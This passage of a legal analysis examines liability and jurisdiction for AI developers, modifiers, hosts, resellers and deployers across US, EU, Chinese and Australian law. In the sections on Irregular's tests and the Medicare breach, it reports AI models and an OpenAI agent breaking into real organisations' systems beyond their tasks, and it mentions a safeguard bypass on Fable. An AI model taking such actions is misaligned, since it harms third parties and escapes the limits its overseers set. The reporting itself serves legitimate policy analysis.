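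No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. For the 2024 ruling, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, but Workday denies them. The company states that customers "maintain full control" of hiring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

That defence fits awkwardly with agency law, where a principal's control is usually a sign that someone is an agent. But in Lin's analysis, close control by customers would make Workday more like the spreadsheet maker, because the employers would have kept the decision for themselves. Her test depends on the function delegated, and she noted that there was no allegation that customers tightly controlled Workday's tools. An appeal court might want more evidence of control before calling a software company an agent.

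If Lin's test survives, it should cover a modifier that fine-tunes a general model to rank CVs and sells the result to employers. It would be harder to apply to Developer A, whose weights the modifier downloaded, because no employer delegated anything to A. This is so even though a general model can take part in a hiring decision. The case of an employer that asks an AI office assistant to compare candidates falls between these two.

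The ruling would not help E much because it interprets the word "agent" in discrimination statutes, and a patient suing for a physical injury can already bring a negligence claim against the supplier.

### The tests run by Irregular

AI companies also hire outside specialists to find out how dangerous their models are. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, builds simulated networks in which models try to hack fictional targets. In 2026 some of these test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI entered real organisations' systems. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

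On 5 August, Meta publicly blamed the contractor, attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had let Meta's model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in another company's service (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). The model was Muse Spark 1.1. Unnamed sources quoted by The Information said it also altered the other company's internal environment (Cyprus Mail, *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026)).

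Google's incidents took place in May, but the public learned of them only in September. Gemini guessed a password at one company and used login details it found in public records at two others, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test But Stopped* (2026). Google said that Gemini had mistaken the websites for part of the test and had stopped in each case before doing further damage. The company saw no need to announce the incidents because its safeguards had worked. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, was milder than Meta about the contractor, saying that Google had made sure the three companies were told and had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process (Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*).

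Irregular described the Meta case as the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, and stressed that no model had escaped or done anything sophisticated. After Google's disclosure, it added that "all known issues on our end" had been fixed weeks earlier. This wording comes close to accepting fault but is not an admission of liability. Anthropic instead referred to a "misunderstanding" between itself and its evaluation partner.

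No court is known to have ruled on who must pay for these incidents. The contracts are not public, so anyone dividing the responsibility has to make assumptions about what the parties promised.

If Irregular guaranteed Meta an environment with no internet connection, it broke the contract by leaving a connection open, however careful its engineers had been. If it promised only reasonable skill and care, Meta must prove that Irregular was careless. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests a third possibility, that the parties never clearly agreed on what the environment would allow. In that case, each would have trouble showing that the other broke a promise.

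Meta's losses might include the cost of its own investigation and anything it paid the other company. Contracts for services like these commonly cap the contractor's liability, often at about a year's fees. The company whose system the model entered has no contract with Irregular, so the cap does not limit that company's claim against Irregular.

**Tort.** That company's clearest claim is against Irregular. A firm that tests models' hacking ability should foresee that a model with an open internet connection may hack someone. In California, AB 316 would stop either defendant from blaming the model.

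Meta would probably not be automatically liable for Irregular's mistakes. Irregular is a separate business that serves several competing developers and builds its own test environments, so it looks like an independent contractor. But American law makes an exception for inherently dangerous work. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that hires a contractor for work with a special danger it should recognise can be liable if the contractor fails to take reasonable precautions. Testing how well a model can break into computers fits that description well. The rule covers only physical harm to people or property, however, and a court might not count an intrusion that damaged nothing.

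Meta could also have been careless. A court would ask whether it had checked the isolation before the test, whether anyone had watched the model's traffic, and what the model had been told. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. An open connection and a false instruction together caused those intrusions. If the developer wrote the instruction without checking that it was true, the contractor's error does not fully excuse the developer.

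A lawyer could use Google's account against Meta by arguing that, if Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, developers can train their models to do so and Meta's model should have stopped too. The comparison relies on Google's own description of events, and the two models may have had different clues. The comparison would also help Google less than it seems, because Gemini had already used somebody else's password when it stopped.

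The amount of damage may decide whether anyone sues. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic messages were not a trespass unless they damaged the computer or impaired its operation. A company whose systems Gemini entered and left may have lost little beyond the cost of checking them. The company whose systems Muse Spark entered has a stronger claim if the report of changes to them is correct.

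Suppose the company lost $2 million and a court assigned 60% of the fault to Irregular and 40% to Meta (the numbers are invented). The loss is economic, so under California's rule the company could collect the full $2 million from Meta. Meta could normally claim $1.2 million back from Irregular, but if their contract capped all claims between them at $500,000, Meta would bear $1.5 million instead of the $800,000 that matches its share of the fault.

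Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. A developer that later used the same environments without checking them would find it much harder to blame the contractor, because the developer already knew how the test could go wrong.

### Section 230 and hosts of model files

Company C, which hosts B's model, has done less than a contractor. In the United States, it would invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum, even if the forum ignored her complaint. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

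A model file resembles a post in that B made it and C only stores it. Weights are also information in the ordinary sense. If E sued C for failing to remove the file, an American judge might well treat the claim as one about publishing and dismiss it.

But E could describe C as the supplier of a defective product. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeal court let a woman sue Amazon over a laptop battery that exploded after she bought it from a third-party seller on the site. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because her claim depended on Amazon's role in the sale and not on the text of the listing. A battery is easy to separate from the information about it, but a model file is both product and information, so a court would have to decide which of the two E's claim is about. E's argument is strongest if C charges for the model and weakest if C offers free storage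 to anyone.

C's position is weaker still if it runs the model. Section 230 protects a service only against liability for information from another "information content provider", defined as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeal court held that a website was not protected for answers it required users to give about their sex and family status, because it had helped to create the unlawful content. When E types a question, C's servers generate a reply that no user wrote. C could argue that B's weights and D's instructions determined the reply, but C's computers produced it, and courts have hardly tested this argument.

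### The hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act

C is in Ireland, so the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 matters more to it. Article 6 exempts a host from liability for information it stores at a customer's request if the host does not know the content is illegal. To be exempt from damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it. The Act forbids any general duty to monitor what customers store, but courts can still order a host to end an infringement. The AI Act expressly leaves these rules in place.

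A host can't easily know what a model will do. A moderator can judge a threatening post in a minute by reading it, but nobody can judge a model by reading its 70 billion parameters. In the hypothetical tests, B's version gave E's kind of dangerous answer in 9% of attempts, and C would have discovered this only by running the model many times with D's instructions. A notice that "this model gives bad medical advice" may not be enough, because the Act treats a host as having knowledge only if a careful operator could identify the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

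It is also unclear when a model file is illegal. The definition of illegal content is broad and includes information that breaks the law through its connection with a product or service. A file made to produce child abuse images would qualify in many countries. A model with a high error rate may be lawful to store but illegal to sell as a medical device.

Courts disagree on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of German song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models output them. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a host could have infringing content on its servers even if no user generated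 anything.

The exemption also assumes a fairly passive host. The Court of Justice has held that a service loses it by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Many model hosts do more than store files:

| What the host does | Section 230 | Digital Services Act, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a file that a user uploaded | Probably protected, unless the claim concerns the sale of a product | Protected until the host knows of the illegality |
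| Writes its own recommendation of the model | Not protected for its own words | May show an active role |
| Trains or converts the model for the user | Uncertain, because the host helped to make the file | Uncertain, because this goes beyond storage |
| Runs the model and returns answers | Weak protection | Probably not protected, since the customer did not supply the answers for storage |

Even if C loses the exemption, E must still prove negligence or another claim to hold C liable. A host that had no sign of a problem will usually have taken reasonable care.

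### The Ultraman rulings

Chinese courts have decided a case about a Hangzhou platform that let users upload pictures, train a small add-on to an image generator and share it. Some users trained add-ons on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, and published the add-ons so that anyone could produce pictures that looked like him. The company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman sued the platform.

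The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform in 2024, and the city's intermediate court upheld the decision that December. The platform had not infringed copyright directly, because the users chose the pictures and trained the add-ons. But it had contributed to the users' infringement and had to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. The judges considered that Ultraman was famous and that the look-alike models were easy to see on the site. The platform also profited from the service and could have taken simple measures, such as blocking the name.

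The title and sample pictures showed what each add-on was for, and the judges did not expect the platform to examine any weights. This largely avoids the problem that model files are unreadable. The same approach would cover a host that displayed a model advertised as having no safeguards against fraud, but not C if B's page described a medical assistant and gave no sign of its errors.

The platform had also supplied the tools for training, so the rulings fit a fine-tuning service better than a site that only stores finished files. A European court could reach a similar result under the Digital Services Act if the platform knew facts that made the infringement apparent. But the Act would not let the court treat the platform as aware merely because the platform could have searched all its files.

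An earlier Ultraman case in the Guangzhou Internet Court concerned a website that sold image generation by passing its customers' requests to another company's model through an API. In February 2024 the court held that the site had itself infringed the rights holder's copyright, and awarded 10,000 yuan. It did not order the site to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the site had not trained the model. The site was therefore liable even though it could not correct the model and could only filter requests and results.

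### Cloud services that resell access

Large cloud companies sell the same kind of access on a greater scale. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from many developers through one interface. The cloud company may run the model on its own servers under a licence, which means it can log requests and add filters. It may instead forward requests to the developer, in which case it may control little more than the customer's account.

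The reseller's contract usually requires the customer to accept the developer's usage rules. This lets the reseller cut off a customer who breaks them, but the contract gives E no rights because she is not a party to it. To hold the reseller liable, she would have to show that the reseller itself was careless, perhaps by ignoring reports that a clinic's chatbot was giving dangerous advice. A reseller with thousands of business customers would not normally have to check how each one uses the model.

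The EU Product Liability Directive is stricter. If B is in Singapore and a company in the EU brings B's product onto the European market, that company is an importer and is strictly liable alongside B, which gives E a defendant inside the EU. A company further down the chain is only a distributor. It becomes liable if E asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. It is easy to call a cloud service an importer when it sells B's finished patient adviser under a resale agreement, but harder when B signs up French customers itself and rents only servers from the cloud service.

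The AI Act also gives importers and distributors duties, such as checking that the provider completed the conformity assessment and supplied instructions. These duties will apply only to high-risk systems, so a reseller of a bare model will not have them.

American product law traditionally holds every commercial seller in the chain strictly liable, although many states protect a seller that did not know of the defect if the injured person can sue the manufacturer. A reseller of B's model would first argue that access to software is a service rather than a product. If that argument failed, the reseller might also be unable to use the protection for innocent sellers, because an American court may have no power over a company in Singapore.

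### Suppliers to governments

A company that sells AI to a government may have duties under the purchase contract that no statute imposes on private sales. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" is the clearest American example. It requires federal agencies to include a clause in new contracts for large language models that requires the model to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If the supplier does not fix a breach of the contract within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the supplier for decommissioning the model.

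The clause binds whoever signs the contract, often a reseller or a consultancy. Suppose a reseller earns $50,000 for supplying developer A's model to an agency, and an update by A makes the model break the clause. If decommissioning costs $300,000, the reseller owes six times what it earned because of a change it did not make. It can protect itself by getting the same promise from A, but only if A is willing to sign. Nobody can get such a promise from a developer whose weights they only downloaded. However, the order lets suppliers show compliance partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and evaluations, which a reseller can pass on.

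Breaking a promise to the government can also cost more than breaking one to a private customer. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A reseller would risk this liability if it certified a model as compliant after seeing tests that showed it wasn't. It would have a good defence if it had honestly relied on A's documents, unless it had recklessly ignored signs that they were wrong.

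Government contracts sometimes protect the supplier from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a maker of military equipment was not liable for a design defect if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the maker had warned of dangers it knew about. A supplier of a language model would struggle to use this defence because agencies describe the tasks they want done, and nobody can yet specify precisely how a model will answer every question.

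## Which country's law applies and which courts can hear the case

Patient E lives in France, company B is in Singapore, developer A is in the United States and company C's servers are in Ireland. Whether French law "applies" to B involves three separate powers that a state may have over people abroad. A state can make law for conduct outside its borders (prescriptive jurisdiction), its courts can hear a case against a foreign party (adjudicative jurisdiction), and its officials can enforce the result by seizing property, blocking a service or arresting someone (enforcement jurisdiction).

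International law gives countries fairly broad power to apply their laws to conduct abroad but strictly limits their power to enforce those laws there. France may regulate a sale from Singapore that injures people in France, but a French bailiff cannot seize money from a Singaporean bank account without the help of a Singaporean court. A country can make the law, hear the case and enforce the judgment by itself only when the defendant is in that country, as in the Yuyao case, where a Chinese court punished people in China for a service on an overseas platform.

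E has little trouble with the first two. France has joined a 1973 Hague convention on which law governs product liability claims, and the EU has its own regulation on the subject. Under both, French law normally applies when the injured person lives in France and was injured there. B sold access to a French clinic, which weakens any objection that it had no reason to expect its product to reach France. French courts also accept cases against foreign companies if the claimant suffered the damage in France.

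The third power, enforcement, is the problem. Singaporean judges generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its court. If B has no office in France and ignores the lawsuit, E could win €10 million and collect almost none of it. If B sends lawyers to Paris to argue the merits, it submits to the court, and E can enforce the judgment in Singapore much more easily. B therefore has a reason to ignore the lawsuit, although France could still seize whatever B owns there, including subscription fees that clinic D owes it.

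E could sue in Singapore instead, where nobody would dispute the court's power over a local company. But Singapore courts have traditionally required that an injury abroad be a legal wrong under both Singapore law and the foreign law, with a limited exception. Singapore law has no close equivalent of the EU's strict product liability, so E might have to prove that B was careless.

### The reach of the AI Act

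Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are established, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. This rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running the system elsewhere. For example, the Act covers a firm in Singapore that analyses a French hospital's scans with an AI system and emails back a report, even though the firm has supplied no software in Europe.

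It is unclear how far the EU AI Act reaches beyond the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that a recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, while the article requires only that someone uses it there. Suppose a French tourist consults a chatbot at a clinic in Singapore and follows its advice after flying home. Read literally, the article makes the clinic subject to the Act, although the clinic never meant to serve anyone in Europe. A court would probably read the article in light of the recital, because otherwise one traveller could bring almost any chatbot in the world under the Act. But a recital cannot override an article, so a cautious company would not rely on that reading.

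The difference does not matter for B, because B sells to a French clinic and knows where the answers will be used. If B sells D a finished high-risk system, B will have a provider's duties when the rules for medical devices take effect in August 2028.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider of a general-purpose model from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before placing the model on the market. This gives authorities a contact inside the EU. The representative must keep the technical documentation for 10 years, give the AI Office information and cooperate with it. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. This warns the regulator but also leaves it without that contact when it needs one.

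The open-source exemption may free A from this duty, and the duty does not apply to B because B is not a model provider. However, the European Commission's *Article 22* requires a similar representative for high-risk systems, so B would need one in 2028.

### Developers that exclude the EU

A developer may first supply its model to a company outside the EU, which then builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point, with the original developer as its provider. Some original developers would rather stay out of Europe than comply. If the developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems, the company that brings the system to the EU becomes the model's provider. Orrick lists this rule among the additions to the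 final text.

If A had excluded the EU, B would be the provider of A's whole model, however small its fine-tune. As the guidelines are written, B could not limit its documentation to its own changes, so it would have to summarise training data it had never seen. If the model had systemic risk, B would also take on the heavier duties for that class.

D, a clinic, could end up in the same position without training anything. Suppose A's and B's terms both exclude the EU, but D's programmers build a patient chat on B's service anyway. D has then put the system into service in the EU, so the Commission could treat D as the provider of a frontier model.

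Licences differ in how far they exclude the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights in its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but expressly lets Europeans use products that contain those models. An American company could therefore sell an app built on such a model in France with Meta's permission, which seems to fall short of the exclusion the Commission wants. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models comes closer, because it excludes the EU from the licensed territory.

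Open weights are a harder case because a developer might forbid European use in its licence and still upload the file where anyone in Paris can download it. Without the licence term, that upload would count as placing the model on the EU market. The Commission has not explained whether the term is enough to change this or whether the developer must also block European downloads. Blocking them would be much better evidence that the developer intended to exclude European users.

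The rule makes sense when a company knowingly brings an excluded model to Europe, since somebody should answer for the model there and the developer tried to keep it out. But it works badly as a way of producing information, because the company must write the documents without the necessary facts, and the developer, the only party that could write them, has lawfully declined to. In practice the rule probably amounts to a ban on using such models in Europe, which may be the best a regulator can do.

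### Finding a defendant inside the EU

E can avoid much of the difficulty of suing B if someone in the EU is liable for B's product. Article 8 of the EU's Product Liability Directive makes both the importer and a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative strictly liable. If there is neither, liability passes to a warehousing and dispatch company (a "fulfilment service provider"). Some online marketplaces can be liable on the same terms as distributors. A French judgment against any of these companies is enforceable in Ireland or Germany with little extra procedure.

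Bird & Bird's *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024* describes this as a cascade that ensures injured people can always find a liable party within the EU. That is too optimistic for models, though plausible for physical goods. Nobody warehouses or packages a model that B runs on a server, so there may be no fulfilment service provider. If B signs up D directly through its website, there may be no importer either. E could argue that D is the importer because it supplied a Singaporean product to patients in France, but D would reply that B had already put the product on the French market by selling it to D.

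E's best hope is then to sue the representative. The Directive's definition covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer, so a representative appointed to handle AI Act paperwork could be strictly liable for a patient's injury. EU medical device law already requires foreign manufacturers to appoint a representative, so if B's adviser is a medical device, E should not have to wait until 2028 to have one to sue. But B may have broken that law too by failing to appoint one.

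Representatives know about this risk and will probably demand insurance and an indemnity from B before signing. This makes operating in Europe more expensive for small foreign modifiers, but it also means somebody has to examine B's finances before B treats patients in France.

### American courts and foreign sellers

Suppose D opens a branch in California and B's chatbot injures a patient there. American courts can hear any claim against a company in the company's home state. Courts in other states need what lawyers call specific personal jurisdiction, which the Constitution allows only if there is a sufficient link between the company, the state and the lawsuit. Courts have struggled for decades to decide whether a website available everywhere has such a link with any particular state.

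The most important recent ruling is *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and several other western states. When a Californian named Briskin bought something from an online shop, Shopify processed the order, placed a cookie on his computer and allegedly added his data to a consumer database (Goldman, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*). Shopify, a Canadian company, argued that California's courts had no power over it. The trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel agreed, but a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed them.

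Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025) reports that earlier decisions required an online company to be physically present in a state or to treat that state differently from others. The Ninth Circuit dropped the requirement of different treatment. It is now enough that the company chose its contacts with the state, that those contacts were not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", and that the company allegedly knew where its customers were. Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* notes that many other federal appeals courts still require a company to aim its conduct at the state.

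B invoices the branch at a Californian address and can see that the questions come from California, so *Briskin* would help the patient there. In a state under a different appeal court, B might defeat the same claim by showing that it offers the same service everywhere. But *Briskin* was a privacy case, and a judge hearing a product claim might focus more on whether B had served a market in the state.

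Developers of open weights are harder to sue. If a researcher in Singapore uploads a free model and someone in California downloads it, the user made that choice, and the researcher may never learn about it. Even under *Briskin*, the researcher's contact with California looks fairly fortuitous. Congress could widen the courts' power in a federal AI law. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that brought foreign defendants before American courts in terrorism cases, reasoning that the Constitution restricts the federal government less than it restricts the states.

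The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can also apply across borders. Since 2001 its definition of a protected computer has expressly included machines outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. It therefore covers a hacker abroad who attacks an American server, such as the foreign defendants in the Storm-2139 case, and an American who attacks a server abroad. Even when the statute applies, the prosecutor must still prove intentional access.

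### Export controls on models and chips

The United States can also block the export of a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology. Open weights were exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American equipment, and National Law Review noted that fine-tuning or quantising such a model did not remove the controls. Someone who modified one abroad could therefore have needed an American licence to pass on the modified version.

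The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. American law no longer has a general licensing rule written for model weights, but the government showed in June 2026 that it could act against a single company without one.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found a way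 around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic called the bypass simple and no worse than known weaknesses in other public models.

The government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter cited in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

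The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated access through an API as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. If the court decides that lifting the controls ended the dispute, it will not rule on whether the government had the power to impose them.

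The episode matters more to deployers than the legal doctrine does, because a clinic that had built its service on Fable lost it overnight through no fault of its own.

A November 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for estimating compute, those chips would need about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule restricts large training runs but hardly affects ordinary fine-tuning.

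For Singapore and four other countries, the rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves, with an exception for companies with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). B's supplier would therefore need a licence before B could import advanced chips, whoever B's customers were. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts the agency's authority here too. The agency had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have been unnecessary if the agency already had this power.

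### Can Washington override the states?

In the United States, a modifier may face California, Texas and New York law at once. Federal law can displace state law (pre-emption) if Congress says so, if a company cannot obey both, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states.

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal statute to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remains binding unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

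Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules are unworkable for software sold nationwide. The argument is strong for small modifiers, who cannot afford lawyers in every state. But most of the laws in dispute exempt small companies or apply only to the largest developers. There is also no comprehensive federal law to replace them, so pre-empting them without enacting one would remove the duties they impose.

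The effect on injured people would depend on the wording. A statute that displaced only state "AI regulation" might leave ordinary negligence law alone but remove AB 316, California's AI-specific rule that defendants may not blame the AI. For medical devices, the outcome has depended on the type of federal review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design of a device that had passed the strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let such claims proceed for a device cleared through a lighter procedure. A Californian patient's claim over a medical chatbot could therefore fail or survive depending on which type of review B had applied for.

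### The Australian Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

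OpenAI's security team documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written.

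Australia clearly has the power to make law covering this event. Its hacking offences cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, and the computer was there. The government is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. An Australian prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving intent as an American one. Australian law lets prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the offence, which is broader than the American approach. But an employee, agent or officer must still have committed the act, and it would be a stretch to read "agent" as including software.

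European law might have been no more effective. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research and testing before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet meets that description, but OpenAI did not intend to test anything on a government website.

The most visible response was a parliamentary inquiry, which questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

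An Australian parliamentary committee can summon people and documents within Australia, and Parliament can punish those who refuse. The committee has no practical way to compel a chief executive in San Francisco to testify, or OpenAI to hand over logs stored there. Kwon came because OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation and keep its business in the country. The committee cannot convict anyone, fine OpenAI for the breach or award damages. Kwon's admissions would be little use in an Australian lawsuit, because parliamentary privilege prevents courts from relying on what witnesses tell a committee.

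Parliament got more information from its own government. At a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. These documents are the source of much of the public timeline. They show what Australian officials knew and when, but not how OpenAI had set up the agent or who was watching it.

Australia could still sue OpenAI for damages in California, where the company is based and jurisdiction would not be in question. The award would probably be small, since the agent apparently deleted nothing and the main cost was the investigation. The Australian government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A duty to report would have helped, because the breach came to light almost three months late. In practice, though, such a duty would bind OpenAI only as long as the company wants to do business in Australia.

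### What treaties require

Treaties can reduce these difficulties by getting states to prohibit the same acts and help each other investigate them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What states must do | Main limit for AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | States that have joined, including the US, France and Australia | Make hacking a crime, preserve evidence, help foreign investigators | The offences require intention |
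| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | States that ratify it, once 40 have done so | Similar offences, and wider sharing of electronic evidence | The same, and critics fear that repressive governments will misuse it |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | States that ratify it, once five have done so | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and provide remedies | States choose how to deal with private companies, and it creates no crimes |
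| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Make it a crime for non-state actors to make, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction | Concerns weapons, not AI |

Despite its age, the Budapest Convention is useful against people who modify models for malicious purposes. It requires states, with some room for reservations, to punish people who supply a computer program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking and intend somebody to use it that way. Someone who fine-tunes an open model to break into bank accounts and sells it to thieves fits that description well, but a company whose agent broke into a portal while looking up health spending does not.

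The Council of Europe convention obliges governments to make remedies available when AI violates human rights, but E could not sue B under it.

### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 after the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology through a private network. Existing treaties mostly bound states, so a private seller could work from a country whose law did not prohibit the sale. The resolution, which was binding immediately without ratification, requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from developing, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping others to do so. States must also protect related materials and control their export.

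Part of the resolution already covers AI. A person who knowingly fine-tunes a model to help a terrorist group make a pathogen is assisting with a biological weapon, and every state should already punish such assistance. The resolution's definition of "related materials" also includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design such weapons, so a state could bring certain model weights within the resolution's duties by adding them to its list.

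A similar resolution for AI would cover private actors, who make up most of those modifying models. It would also close the gaps between national laws that let someone remove a model's safeguards wherever this is legal. Extradition would become easier, because states usually extradite only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to own a nerve agent, whereas most fine-tuning is harmless and much of it is useful. States could agree on a prohibition in 2004 because they already agreed on what was forbidden, but no treaty defines a forbidden model. Guarding enriched uranium works because it is scarce and hard to move, whereas a model's weights fit on a portable drive and border controls cannot recover them once they are public.

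Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws without defining the phrase, and states have implemented it unevenly, partly because many lack the staff and money. Some governments objected that the fifteen members of the Security Council should not legislate for all other states. The United States or China could veto a new resolution, and both have companies that would have to comply.

A resolution limited to people who knowingly adapt or supply a model for mass-casualty weapons could avoid most of these objections. It would not affect ordinary modifiers, and it would make explicit a duty that most states arguably already have. It would not help E enforce a judgment against a careless company in another country, where such a judgment has little effect. For that she needs treaties on the recognition of civil judgments, such as the 2019 Hague convention, which the EU has joined. Under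 it, a member state's courts must enforce many awards for physical injury if the act that caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. Her award might not meet that condition, because B did its training in Singapore.

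## Why enforcement is difficult in practice

Most of the rules on modifiers and deployers depend on somebody finding the person who broke them. This is fairly easy in patient E's case, because she knows which clinic treated her and the clinic knows who sold it the chatbot. It would be harder if an anonymous user downloaded developer A's model, trained it to stop refusing requests and uploaded the result under an invented name, and a fraudster then used it against hundreds of pensioners.

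Enforcement requires someone to notice that a model was involved, trace it to the original model, identify who changed it, prove that the change caused the harm, and obtain an effective remedy. As an illustration, if each of these five stages succeeded independently in 70% of cases, about 17% of cases would get through all of them (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), though the 70% is invented and real stages are not independent. A company that sells under its own name is easy to find, sue and collect from, while an anonymous uploader may be out of reach at every stage.

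### Noticing the harm

A pensioner who receives a persuasive email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image may never see the image. Often the company that runs the model is the first to know, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach, or a user complains, as happened with Alien Chat.

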